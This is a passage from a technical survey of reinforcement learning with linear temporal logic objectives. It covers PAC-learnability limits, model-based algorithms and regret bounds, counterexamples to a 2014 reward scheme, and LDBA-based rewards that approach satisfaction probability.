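Averaging rewards over an endless run avoids this problem. If the robot receives 1 at every step after it has reached the target, its long-run average is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, no matter how long it took. Averaging is less suited to recurrence, because a robot that visits the dock once in a million steps satisfies GF dock but can earn almost the same average as one that never visits it. Alur and colleagues use such runs to prove that no single reward scheme based only on labels is right for GF dock in every MDP. They left open whether a scheme fitted to the states and actions of each MDP could work for all of LTL. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Le and colleagues converts LTL to average rewards on the product MDP.

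Alur and colleagues also considered changing the MDP along with the rewards, for example by adding states. They require each step in the new MDP to use at most one step in the original, so that a learner can simulate the new MDP without knowing the transition probabilities. For safety requirements, no such construction with discounted rewards can ensure that every sufficiently good policy in the new MDP is also good in the original. A small change in transition probabilities changes discounted values only slightly, but it can make satisfaction probabilities jump, as in the patrol example.

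At about the same time as Yang and colleagues, they proved a second impossibility theorem for safety. It uses a different definition of PAC learning, in which the learner outputs a policy after every step and may make at most N mistakes over its lifetime, at any time. The proof again uses two MDPs with two actions. In each, one action is safe and the other carries a tiny risk of an accident, but the roles are reversed, so no policy is near-optimal in both. Since the learner may make only N mistakes, more than half of its first 2N + 1 policies must be near-optimal in the MDP it is in. If the risk is small enough, the learner will probably have seen no accident by then and will have produced the same policies in either MDP. More than half of these policies would then have to be near-optimal in each MDP, which is impossible because at least one policy would have to be near-optimal in both.

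### Four ways out

Yang and colleagues list four ways to get a useful guarantee despite their theorem. Each gives up one of its conditions.

The designer can use a **finitary objective**, which sets a deadline, and accept that the guarantee ends at the deadline. Such requirements soon become unwieldy in plain LTL, where "stay out of the pit for 100 steps" is a conjunction of 100 terms, so researchers have designed specification languages that express them briefly.

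One option is to **accept a best-effort guarantee**. The algorithm runs for a given time and reports the smallest tolerance ε it can support, rather than meeting one chosen by the user. The reported ε may be 1, in which case there is no useful guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 algorithm of this kind by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger for guarantee formulas. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, that algorithm's guarantee also relies on knowing p_min, so it combines this approach with the next.

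A learner can guarantee success if enough is known about the environment in advance. If an engineer knows that p is at least 0.001 and that the robot is in one of the two MDPs above, 2,302 samples at the start are enough for 95 per cent confidence. In more complex environments, a lower bound on p_min similarly limits how easily sampling can miss a transition. Fu and Topcu's algorithm instead assumes a bound on the time the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, and others assume a bound on the expected distance to the target, measured in steps. In the two MDPs, this distance is 1/p under the best policy, so knowing it gives p. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends the distance-based approach to games in which players take turns. The learner cannot check any of these bounds from samples alone, and if the bound it relies on is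 wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

One option is to change what the formula means, by using an objective that looks like LTL but gives less weight to the distant future. In 2021 it was still unclear whether several such objectives were PAC-learnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gave a general test. An objective gives every infinite run a score, and it is PAC-learnable if, for every ε, there is some horizon H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, everything after step 917 adds at most 0.01 to the score. An LTL formula scores each run either 0 or 1, so it can pass the test only if the first H steps completely decide the score, which is what makes a formula finitary.

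Yang and colleagues used this test to prove that three existing objectives are PAC-learnable. The first is the reward machine, an automaton that gives discounted rewards as it reads the labels of a run. The other two are the LDBA-based objective of Bozkurt and colleagues and geometric LTL, in which temporal operators expire after a random time. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so an objective that fails it may still be learnable.

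The guarantee then applies to the new objective, which can disagree with the original formula. For the robot with the two routes, a PAC learner that maximises discounted reward with γ = 0.99 will reliably choose the quick route, which is wrong for the formula. Several of these objectives approach the formula as γ tends to 1, but Alur and colleagues point out that how close γ must be to 1 depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

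## Learning a model first, with extra assumptions

A learned-model method estimates transition probabilities from samples and then plans with them. For most formulas, it cannot have a PAC guarantee that holds in every environment, so researchers assume some extra knowledge of the MDP or accept a different guarantee.

### Known and unknown states

The algorithm that Fu and Topcu published in 2014 divides the states of the MDP into known and unknown. A state becomes known once the robot has tried each action there often enough to estimate its outcomes accurately. To plan, the algorithm combines its current model with a DRA and replaces all the unknown states with a single state that counts as a success. The best policy in this model leads the robot either to an accepting end component or to an unknown state, so the algorithm needs no separate rule for exploring. It computes a new policy only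 when another state becomes known, which happens at most once per state.

The user has to supply the mixing time T. From every starting state, the optimal policy's probability of reaching an accepting end component within T steps must be within ε of its probability of ever reaching one. In the building example, a robot that keeps choosing careful at the entry reaches the dock within n steps with probability 0.857·(1 − 0.3ⁿ), so T = 4 is enough for ε = 0.01. In the slow version of careful, where each attempt moves the robot out of the entry with probability 0.0007, T is about 6,400.

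Knowing T reduces an endless task to one of T steps, which limits how much estimation errors can add up. Fu and Topcu prove that if an MDP has N states and every estimated probability is within ε/(NT) of the true one, then for every policy the estimated chance of success within T steps is within ε of the true chance. The automaton adds no randomness, so its size does not affect the accuracy needed, although a more demanding formula can increase T. With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm finds a policy within 3ε of optimal in a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

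Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*, point out that the method also requires the graph of possible transitions. Suppose the dock had two detours, one safe and the other with a tiny risk of the pit. A robot at the dock is already in the accepting component formed by the safe detour, so T is the same however small the other detour's risk is. Until the robot falls, it cannot tell from the data which detour is safe, and T does not limit how long it may take to fall.

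Fu and Topcu tested the algorithm on an MDP with eight states, a recurrence requirement, T = 15 and δ = 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.01, all states became known after 274,968 steps, and the policy was optimal. With a tolerance of 0.05, learning took 55,321 steps, and the resulting policy succeeded from one state with probability 0.22, compared with an optimum of 0.22445.

These step counts are too low to support the guarantee, because the rule for declaring a state known contains a mistake. It multiplies the variance of each estimate by a constant and compares the result with ε/(NT). But a margin of error depends on the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and much larger when both are small. The mistake shows in the results, where halving the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.01 only doubled the number of steps. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many samples. For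 an outcome with probability ½, the printed rule requires about 18,000 tries in this test, and the correct rule about 1.2 billion. The policies were still good, which suggests that the proof requires far more accuracy than this MDP needs.

In a second test, a robot patrolled three cells of a 10-by-10 grid in order and avoided unsafe ones. The ground was pavement, grass, gravel or sand, and the robot's moves were least reliable on sand. With T = 50, learning took 155,089 steps and 27 minutes and produced the optimal policy. The algorithm updated its policy only four times, once per type of terrain, so it apparently pooled the data from all cells of the same type. Pooling saves many samples, but it requires knowing in advance which cells behave alike.

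### Other quantities a learner can use

A lower bound on p_min deals with the two detours. If the bound is 0.01, for example, 459 safe tries are enough to rule out a fall with 99 per cent confidence.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, rely on such a bound when the task is to reach a target. They report that earlier methods would have to run for longer than the age of the universe to give PAC guarantees for a handful of states, while theirs often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. Perez and colleagues rely on the ε-recurrence time, a kind of mixing time that measures how long a run takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) use the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it.

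### Regret

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, also assume a bound on p_min, but they measure learning by its total cost. Training consists of episodes that begin in the initial state, and the algorithm picks a policy for each one. If v* is the highest possible satisfaction probability and vₖ is that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

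R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

In the building example, each episode in which the robot uses rough instead of careful adds 0.857 − 0.8 = 0.057 to the regret. An algorithm is regret-free if its average regret per episode, R(K)/K, tends to zero, so the total may keep growing, but more slowly than K. Majumdar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors.

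This gives a bound for every finite K, unlike an asymptotic guarantee. Once the bound on R(K)/K is below some tolerance, a user can stop and pick one of the K policies used so far at random, and on average it will fall short of the optimum by less than that tolerance. The latest policy may still be bad, because a learner that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is optimal in all others, also has regret proportional to √K. Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free algorithm can therefore produce non-optimal policies infinitely often.

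The core of the algorithm handles reach-avoid tasks, which have the form ¬bad U goal. Before each episode, it uses the data so far to build a set of plausible transition probabilities, much like an interval MDP. Majumdar and colleagues replace the minimum in robust value iteration with a maximum, so the algorithm plans for the best case in this set instead of the worst. With a margin of 0.05 on every probability at the entry, careful has a best-case value of 0.65/0.7, or about 0.929, and rough has 0.85. If the robot had tried rough only a few times and the margin for rough were 0.2, rough would have a best-case value of 1 and the robot would choose it. More trials would then narrow the margin and lower the value until careful had the higher one. The learner therefore keeps trying an action for as long as it might be the best.

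During an episode, the robot follows the optimistic policy and goes back to the start whenever it enters a bad state. The episode ends when it reaches the goal or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, a policy that looked good in the optimistic model but never reached the goal would keep the robot in the same episode forever. The algorithm sets the deadline for episode k to the smallest number of steps after which, in the optimistic model, the chance of not having reached the goal is at most 1/√k. Over K episodes these chances add up to at most 2√K. If the model were exact, on average at most 200 of the first 10,000 episodes would miss their deadlines. The proof counts each missed deadline as a regret of 1, the maximum, and adds a term for the model's errors, which also grows roughly as √K.

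### From LTL to reach-avoid

Once the learner has the graph of possible transitions, it forms the product of the graph and a DRA. It then labels the product's accepting end components as the goal and the other end components as bad, and runs the reach-avoid algorithm on the product.

The printed version of this step contains two mistakes. First, it tests only the maximal end components of the full product, which is the same gap as in the definition by Velasquez and colleagues. Second, it labels every non-accepting component as bad, even one that the robot can leave. If the robot could wait at the entry, the entry with the action "wait" would be a non-accepting component, and the algorithm would treat the starting position as a failure. A state should count as bad only if the robot cannot reach any accepting component from it.

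The algorithm uses the bound on p_min mainly to learn the graph. For each state, it learns a policy that reaches the state with positive probability. It then runs this policy repeatedly and tries each action in that state until any transition that has not occurred is very probably impossible. Majumdar and colleagues describe this procedure as polynomial, but their bound on the number of steps grows with (1/p_min)^(4|S|), where |S| is the number of states. For 10 states and p_min = 0.01, the bound exceeds 10⁸⁰.

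The regret bound also depends on p_min, because it grows with the longest deadline. For the same 10 states, the proof allows deadlines of more than 10²² steps. The algorithm computes the actual deadlines as it runs, so a user can put those into the bound instead. Even with deadlines of at most 50 steps, four actions and δ = 0.1, the largest term of the bound would take about 280 million episodes to fall below an average of 1 per episode. Until then the bound is useless, since no policy can have a regret above 1.

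The algorithm did much better in experiments than one would expect from these figures. On a grid with 17 states, the average regret over ten runs fell sharply within the first few episodes. On a grid with five states, the algorithm converged much faster than that of Perez and colleagues, which updates its policy only after collecting enough samples. The researchers gave their algorithm the graph in these tests, arguing that a graph learned once for a system can be reused for any formula. The task was also easy, because a failed move left the robot where it was. Any route that avoided the walls therefore succeeded with probability 1, and the learner did not need accurate estimates.

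### Guessing p_min in stages

Fu and Topcu mention that a user who does not know a suitable T can start with T = 1 and increase it step by step. Palasamudram and colleagues use the same idea for p_min in an algorithm published in 2026. In stage k, the algorithm sets its guess for p_min, its tolerance ε and its failure chance δ all to 1/2ᵏ. If p_min is 0.01, the guess first becomes low enough in stage 7, when it is 1/128. The algorithm does not detect this and keeps lowering the guess.

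In each stage the robot performs simulated runs. It takes an action that was best according to the previous stage with probability 1 − μ, and a random one with probability μ. The algorithm then computes a lower estimate of each transition probability by subtracting the margin of error from the observed frequency. These estimates add up to less than 1, and the missing probability could belong to any outcome. The algorithm computes a lower bound on the chance of reaching the target by giving the missing part the value 0, and an upper bound by giving it the value 1.

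For the careful action with a margin of 0.05, the lower estimates are 0.55 for the dock, 0.25 for staying at the entry and 0.05 for the pit, which leaves 0.15 missing. The lower bound L and the upper bound U on the chance of reaching the dock then satisfy

L = 0.55 + 0.25·L and U = 0.55 + 0.25·U + 0.15.

The solutions are L ≈ 0.733 and U ≈ 0.933, on either side of the true value of 0.857. More samples reduce the missing probability and bring the bounds closer together.

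Loops can prevent this. Suppose a robot can go back and forth between two rooms that do not contain the target. The upper bound starts at 1 in both rooms and stays there, because the robot can always move to the other room, where the bound is also 1. The algorithm therefore collapses each maximal end component into a single state. Moves inside it get the value 1 if it contains the target and 0 otherwise, while actions that can leave it remain available. The two rooms then get the value of their best exit, or 0 if they have none.

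The learner has to recognise an end component from samples, and for this it uses its guess for p_min. It accepts a set of states as an end component only after the robot has tried every action inside it at least

ln δ_C / ln(1 − 1/2ᵏ)

times without leaving, where δ_C is the accepted chance of missing an exit. In stage 7, this takes about 880 tries for δ_C = 0.001. If the guess is too high, the algorithm may overlook a rare exit and collapse a set that the robot can in fact leave. Each stage recomputes all the bounds from scratch, so a later stage can correct the error.

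### Why only finitely many stages fail

Once the guess is at or below p_min, enough runs ensure that stage k returns a policy within 1/2ᵏ of optimal, with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The algorithm considers only the finitely many memoryless deterministic policies on the collapsed or original MDP, so there is a gap between the highest value and the next highest. When 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, any policy within 1/2ᵏ of optimal is optimal.

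For the task of reaching the dock from the entry, p_min is 0.1 and the gap between careful and rough is 0.057. The guess for p_min becomes low enough in stage 4, and the tolerance becomes low enough in stage 5. From stage 5 on, each stage k returns the optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

The chance of at least one failure after stage m is then at most 1/2ᵐ⁺¹ + 1/2ᵐ⁺² + …, which equals 1/2ᵐ. After stage 20, it is less than one in a million. Because this chance tends to zero, the probability of infinitely many failures is 0, a result called the Borel–Cantelli lemma. With a fixed failure chance, such as an independent probability of 0.01 at every stage, failures would keep occurring forever.

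Palasamudram and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap between policies, but it can be extremely small. For 10 states, four actions and probabilities in whole percentages, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, and the tolerance does not fall below it until about stage 630.

The proof covers reaching a target, but Palasamudram and colleagues note that it extends to LTL because the remaining work, finding the states from which a policy can succeed with probability 1, depends only on the graph. For an endless patrol, however, the guess has to be low enough to get the graph right. If the detour carries a risk of one in a million, the guess becomes low enough only in stage 20, and ruling out such a risk with 99.9 per cent confidence takes about seven million safe trips.

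### The worst case and the tests

The number of runs in each stage has to be large enough for the robot to see even the rarest transition many times. Palasamudram and colleagues show that a single run includes any given transition with probability at least

(μp / |A|)^|S|,

where p is the guess for p_min and |A| the number of actions. The formula describes a chain of states in which the robot has to pick the one right action at random and then get the least likely outcome, over and over. With 10 states, four actions, μ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, each step has probability 0.00025, and the whole chain has probability of about 10⁻³⁶. At a million runs per second, seeing the transition once would take on average more than two trillion times the age of the universe.

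Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number of runs "astronomically large", and their program uses a much smaller number that grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states discovered. The program also ends a run when it has found no new states for a long time, and stops training when the bounds no longer improve much. These changes make the program practical, but the proof no longer applies to it.

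They tested the program on nine standard verification benchmarks, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours on one processor core.

| Benchmark | States | Transitions seen | Best success probability | Learned policy | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 71.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Consensus 2 | 272 | 98.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| Pacman | 498 | 48.4% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
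| Firewire Abst | 623 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 12.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |
| Philosophers MDP 3 | 956 | 35.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 92.5% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 2.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |

The policies stopped improving at a median stage of 2, with success probabilities at or close to the best possible. This doesn't follow from the proof, because in stage 2 the guess for p_min and the tolerance are both still 0.25. One reason the policies did better than the worst case is that the worst-case formula counts only random exploration, whereas the algorithm also favours untried actions, because their upper bound is 1. The formula also counts transitions too rare to matter. If even the best policy reaches some part of the MDP with probability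 10⁻²⁰, ignoring that part hardly changes the chance of success.

The benchmarks may also have been easy. In six of them the best policy succeeds with probability 1, and in Zeroconf the best probability is 0 to two decimal places, so no policy could do noticeably worse. Palasamudram and colleagues do not report how well a random policy does, so we can't tell how much the algorithm had to learn. The number of states also doesn't predict how many samples the algorithm needs. CSMA 2-2 needed over a thousand times as many samples as Rabin 3, even though Rabin 3 has about 27 times as many states.

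In the dining philosophers benchmark, the policy was already optimal in stage 2, but the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16. The researchers detected this early success by measuring how often the policy reached the target. A user relying only on the algorithm's bounds would have had to wait many more stages to know that the policy was good.

### The memory a model takes

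A learned model can be reused when the requirement changes. The model still describes how the robot moves, so the learner only needs a new automaton and a new plan. Fu and Topcu name this as the main advantage of storing a model, and memory use as the drawback. In the worst case, a model needs a count for every combination of state, action and next state, which is |S|²·|A| numbers, while Q-learning needs only |S|·|A| action values.

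The worst case is rare because most actions have few possible outcomes. In Rabin 3, a full table would have about 771 million entries per action, but the learner observed only about 2,800 transitions and needed to store no others.

With the automaton, learning a model can even take less memory than Q-learning. A model needs counts only for the robot's own states, since the automaton's moves are given, whereas Q-learning needs values for the whole product. The large simulated environment with foam walls had at most 1,216 pairs of state and controller, and the automaton had 17 states. If each controller has up to five outcomes, the model takes about 6,000 counts, while Q-learning takes 17 · 1,216 = 20,672 action values. Planning on the model also takes one value for each of the 10,336 product states, but the total is still smaller.

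Q-learning needs less memory than a learned model when cells are small and motion is random. If an action can carry a vehicle to any of 1,000 nearby cells, the model needs up to 1,000 counts for that action in each cell, while Q-learning with the same automaton needs 17 values. For an object that moves freely in space, there are a trillion cells, so both tables are far too large.

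## The first model-free reward for LTL and why it fails

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, derived the rewards that a method such as Q-learning needs from the acceptance condition of the DRA. Yang and colleagues credit them with first proposing LTL as an objective for model-free learning. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues also claimed to prove that their method finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 whenever one exists, but Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used two four-state MDPs to show that the proof is wrong.

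### Rewards from a Rabin pair

Sadigh and colleagues turn each pair (L, K) of the DRA into a reward on the states of the product MDP. The robot receives R₊ in states of K, the set it should visit infinitely often, −R₋ in states of L, the set it should visit only finitely often, and 0 elsewhere. In the earlier example of patrolling the dock and the site, it would receive R₊ for each completed round and −R₋ at every step after falling into the pit.

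The learner maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. A discount factor γ close to 1 is meant to keep the robot returning to K, and a large penalty is meant to stop it from returning to L. If the DRA has several pairs, the learner produces one policy per pair, using one reward at a time. It then examines the possible transitions under each policy to see whether any policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

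None of these rewards depends on a transition probability. The learner updates the automaton from the labels it observes, as the classical controller does, so it can always determine the current product state and that state's reward.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm, including Q-learning, can use such a reward, but the algorithm in the 2014 paper learns a model. It counts transitions, pooling the counts from all product states that share a robot state, and uses the estimated probabilities to update its values.

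Training also needs resets, because once the automaton has failed, the robot can never earn a positive reward again. The algorithm returns the automaton to its initial state, without moving the robot, after a violation or after a set time if the recurring goals do not occur.

### The claimed guarantee

If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the theorem guarantees that there is a Rabin pair for which every reward-maximising policy also does so, provided γ and the penalty are beyond certain thresholds. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.99, the theorem gives no guarantee. Sadigh and colleagues conjectured that suitable rewards would lead to the most successful policy in that case too.

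Even for one pair, the two thresholds cannot be independent. Suppose the robot has to pass through a state of L once to reach a place where it earns 1 at every step. With γ = 0.98, those rewards are worth less than 50, so a penalty of 100 would outweigh them and the robot would avoid L. The proof fixes the penalty first and then chooses γ close enough to 1, but the theorem allows any larger penalty with the same γ.

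### A grid and a traffic network

The first test was a 5-by-5 grid in which the robot had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and avoid region C. Each action favoured a diagonal direction. For example, "upper right" moved the robot right or up with probability 0.4 each, and otherwise left it in place. The product had 150 states and one Rabin pair. Sadigh and colleagues set both the reward and the penalty to 500 and γ to 0.98, and trained with random actions for 600 trials of 200 steps each. They report that the algorithm converged to a satisfying policy.

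The second test was a simulated road network with two sets of traffic lights and four roads, which could hold 40, 50, 30 and 30 vehicles. Every 15 seconds, the controller chose which of two roads got a green light at each intersection. Sadigh and colleagues divided the queue lengths into four, five, two and two ranges, which gives 80 combinations. They also recorded the last of the four possible actions, so the MDP had 320 states. The requirement was

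FG(x₁ ≤ 30 ∧ x₂ ≤ 30) ∧ GF(x₃ ≤ 10) ∧ GF(x₄ ≤ 10) ∧ G((green₂ ∧ X ¬green₂) → (XX ¬green₂ ∧ XXX ¬green₂)),

where xᵢ is the number of vehicles queuing on road i. From some point on, the first two queues must never exceed 30, and the other two must keep returning to 10 or fewer. When the light on road 2 turns red, it must stay red for at least three steps, or 45 seconds, which would give pedestrians time to cross. The DRA had 37 states and one pair, so the product had 11,840 states.

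Sadigh and colleagues compared three controllers. The first was a fixed schedule that gave each road in turn a green light for three steps, and it left more than 30 vehicles on road 2. The second, a policy computed from an inaccurate traffic model, did much better but still violated the formula. The third was that same policy after further learning on the correct model, and it "empirically often satisfies" the formula.

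The paper gives no success rate and shows only a sample trajectory for each controller. A finite simulation cannot confirm that queues stay short forever. Sadigh and colleagues say that a controller that always succeeds may not exist, in which case their theorem would not apply. However, Hahn and colleagues later found a maximum satisfaction probability of 1 in a version of the network with 122 states and a nine-state automaton. If the same is true of the original network, a controller that succeeds only "often" falls short of what was possible. The test still suggests that learning can improve a policy based on a rough model.

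### When success needs more than one pair

The first counterexample is a square of four cells. The action "rest" leaves the robot where it is. The action "go" takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The moves for p = ½ are as follows.

| Cell | Label | Where "go" leads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | east ½, north ½ |
| East | g₀ | start ½, forbidden ½ |
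| North | g₁ | start ½, forbidden ½ |
| Forbidden | b | the run has already failed |

The requirement is

(FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b.

The robot should go once and then rest wherever it arrives. This policy succeeds with probability 1.

The DRA has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁. Under the first pair, the robot receives a reward of R₊ at each step in the east cell and a penalty of R₋ at each step in the start or north cell. The forbidden cell leads to a failed automaton state that belongs to neither L nor K, so the reward there is 0.

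If the robot arrives in the north cell, resting there would cost R₋ at every step forever. The learner therefore prefers to go again, which gives the robot an even chance of returning to the start for another attempt or ending up in the forbidden cell. The probability x of eventually settling in the east cell satisfies

x = ½ + ½ · ½ · x,

so x = ⅔. The long-run average reward is ⅔R₊, compared with ½R₊ − ½R₋ for the correct policy. When γ is close enough to 1, discounted rewards rank the two policies in the same way.

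No penalty reverses this ranking, and adding one for the forbidden cell does not help either. The table gives the average rewards for R₊ = 1.

| Penalty R₋ | Correct policy | Learned policy | Learned policy if the forbidden cell also costs R₋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 0.67 | −2.67 |

A larger penalty only makes the correct policy score worse, because half of its successful runs end in the north cell, where this reward function applies the penalty forever. For general p, the learned policy reaches the east cell and stays there with probability 1/(2 − p), and the correct policy does so with probability p. The first probability is always larger, because 1 − p(2 − p) = (1 − p)² is positive.

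The second pair leads to the opposite policy, which rests in the north cell and gambles in the east. It succeeds with probability 1/(1 + p), which is again ⅔ for p = ½. The final check would correctly reject both policies, so the method would find no solution, although a simple one exists.

The error in the proof is to assume that a policy with satisfaction probability 1 succeeds through the same pair in every run. Here the correct policy succeeds through the first pair in some runs and through the second in others. The classical algorithm handles this by collecting the accepting end components for all pairs before it maximises the probability of reaching one.

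Adding the two rewards together would not fix the method. The robot would receive R₊ − R₋ per step for staying in either the east or the north cell. This amount is negative because the proof requires the penalty to be larger than the reward, so the forbidden cell, with a reward of 0, would become the best place to end up.

### When failure only means that rewards stop

The theorem can fail even with a single pair. In the second counterexample, the requirement is G ¬blue ∧ GF green. The robot can choose a safe action that lets it visit a green cell on every second step forever. It can also choose a risky action, which leads to another green cell with probability p and to a blue cell with probability 1 − p. If it reaches the green cell, it can stay there and count as visiting green at every step. (A caption in the 2018 version gives a safe green cell as the second outcome, but this must be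 a misprint, because the action would then carry no risk.)

The automaton has one pair, and its set L is empty, so there is no penalty. A run that enters the blue cell only stops earning rewards. The safe policy earns ½R₊ per step on average, and the risky one earns pR₊. If p = 0.51, the learner prefers a policy that fails 49 per cent of the time to one that never fails.

An engineer could try a different automaton for the same formula, with the failed state in L. The risky policy then earns pR₊ − (1 − p)R₋, and the safe policy is better if

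R₋ / R₊ > (p − ½) / (1 − p).

The right-hand side is 4 for p = 0.9, 49 for p = 0.99 and 499 for p = 0.999. For each value of p, some penalty works, but no single penalty works for all values, and the learner does not know p.

Sometimes no penalty works at all. Replace the blue cell with a closed room that contains nothing green, and shorten the requirement to GF green. The robot can still fail, but now the automaton cannot tell a step in the closed room from a step on the way to the next green cell. Suppose the engineer charges a penalty c for every step without green and sets R₊ = 1. The safe policy earns ½ − ½c on average, and the risky one p − (1 − p)c. The difference between them is

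p − (1 − p)c − (½ − ½c) = (p − ½)(1 + c).

For p above ½, this is positive whatever the penalty, so the learner always takes the risk.

The closed room is a rejecting end component, meaning that the robot can stay in it forever but cannot satisfy the formula there. The proof compares the learned policy with a successful one at a state from which the learned policy fails, and assumes that the successful policy would earn a positive total reward from that state. This assumption is false in the closed room, where no policy can earn a positive total.

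### How often and how likely

Under a memoryless policy, the robot eventually settles into some recurring set of states C. If it visits K a fraction f(C) of the time in that set, and L is empty, then

average reward = R₊ · Σ P(settling in C) · f(C),

satisfaction probability = Σ P(settling in C), over accepting sets C only.

The first sum weights each accepting set by how often rewards arrive there, while the second gives it full weight as long as rewards keep arriving. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, one policy is certain to accept once every ten steps. Another has a ½ probability of accepting at every step and otherwise never accepts. With R₊ = 1, the first policy has an average reward of 0.1 and a satisfaction probability of 1, while the second has 0.5 for both.

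The difference is harmless if the robot can never get permanently stuck. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) proves that average-reward learning converges for "absolute liveness" requirements in communicating MDPs. Absolute liveness means that a successful run stays successful whatever finite beginning is added to it. In a communicating MDP, the robot can get from any state to any other. Neither the blue cell nor the closed room meets these conditions.

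Average rewards can also work for all of LTL if the reward does not depend on how often the robot visits K. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), Le and colleagues achieve this by giving a reward of 1 at every step once the robot has committed to a routine that satisfies the formula. Giving a reward of 1 anywhere in an accepting end component would not work, because the robot could stay in part of it without ever visiting K. Their result answers the question Alur and colleagues left open, but the reward needs memory. For example, if a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once, a reward that depends only on the current move gives the same long-run average whether the car goes there once or never.

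Mungojerrie, a program for learning from such requirements, still offers the 2014 reward, with a warning that it "may produce incorrect results". Hahn and colleagues replaced the DRA with an LDBA and designed a reward whose value approaches the satisfaction probability, no matter how rarely the accepting transitions recur.

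## Rewards that approach the satisfaction probability

A reward for LTL should give nearly full credit to a robot that returns to accepting states forever, however rarely, and little credit to one that eventually stops returning. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) achieves this with two discount factors, building on a method by Hahn and colleagues that ends each run at random. Both methods use an LDBA and work without knowledge of the transition probabilities or even of which transitions are possible.

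### The automaton's guesses become actions

A DRA can have several accepting pairs, and Sadigh and colleagues' reward failed partly because the learner had to commit to one pair in advance. An LDBA has a single set of accepting states, so one reward covers every way of satisfying the formula, but the learner also has to make the automaton's nondeterministic choices. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) describes such a choice as a single "guess".

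In the product MDP, a jump to automaton state q′ is an extra action ε_q′, which moves only the automaton:

P((s, q), ε_q′, (s, q′)) = 1.

In the earlier square of four cells, the robot had to settle in either the east or the north cell. It can now go once, see which cell it has reached, and then jump to the part of the automaton that checks for that cell. If it rests in that cell, it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

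If the robot jumps too early or to the wrong part, the automaton rejects the run. The robot cannot undo the jump, but it can guess differently in the next training episode. A bad guess can only lower the score, because the automaton never accepts a run that violates the formula. Hahn and colleagues also rely on a theorem that some memoryless policy on the product achieves the maximum satisfaction probability if the translation from LTL produces a suitable LDBA.

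### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues add a target state t to the product and choose a number ζ slightly below 1. Whenever the robot takes an accepting transition, the run moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as usual. The learner maximises the probability of reaching t. A program can implement the move to t by tossing a biased coin after each accepting transition and ending the episode with a reward of 1 if the coin selects t. For ζ = 0.99, this happens about once in 100 tosses.

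A run with n accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζⁿ. If accepting transitions recur forever, this probability tends to 1, however rarely they occur. In the earlier example, where average reward favoured the wrong policy, the policy that is certain to accept once every ten steps therefore scores 1, and the policy with a ½ probability of never accepting scores ½.

A run that takes some accepting transitions and then fails also has a chance of reaching t. Let a be a policy's satisfaction probability and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the robot settles into its final routine. Hahn and colleagues prove that

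a ≤ probability of reaching t ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f.

The learner therefore prefers an optimal policy once (1 − ζ) · f is smaller, for every policy, than the gap between the highest satisfaction probability and the next highest. If f is at most 200 and the gap is 0.05, any ζ above 0.99975 is enough. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, because a policy that risks failure reaches t with probability below 1.

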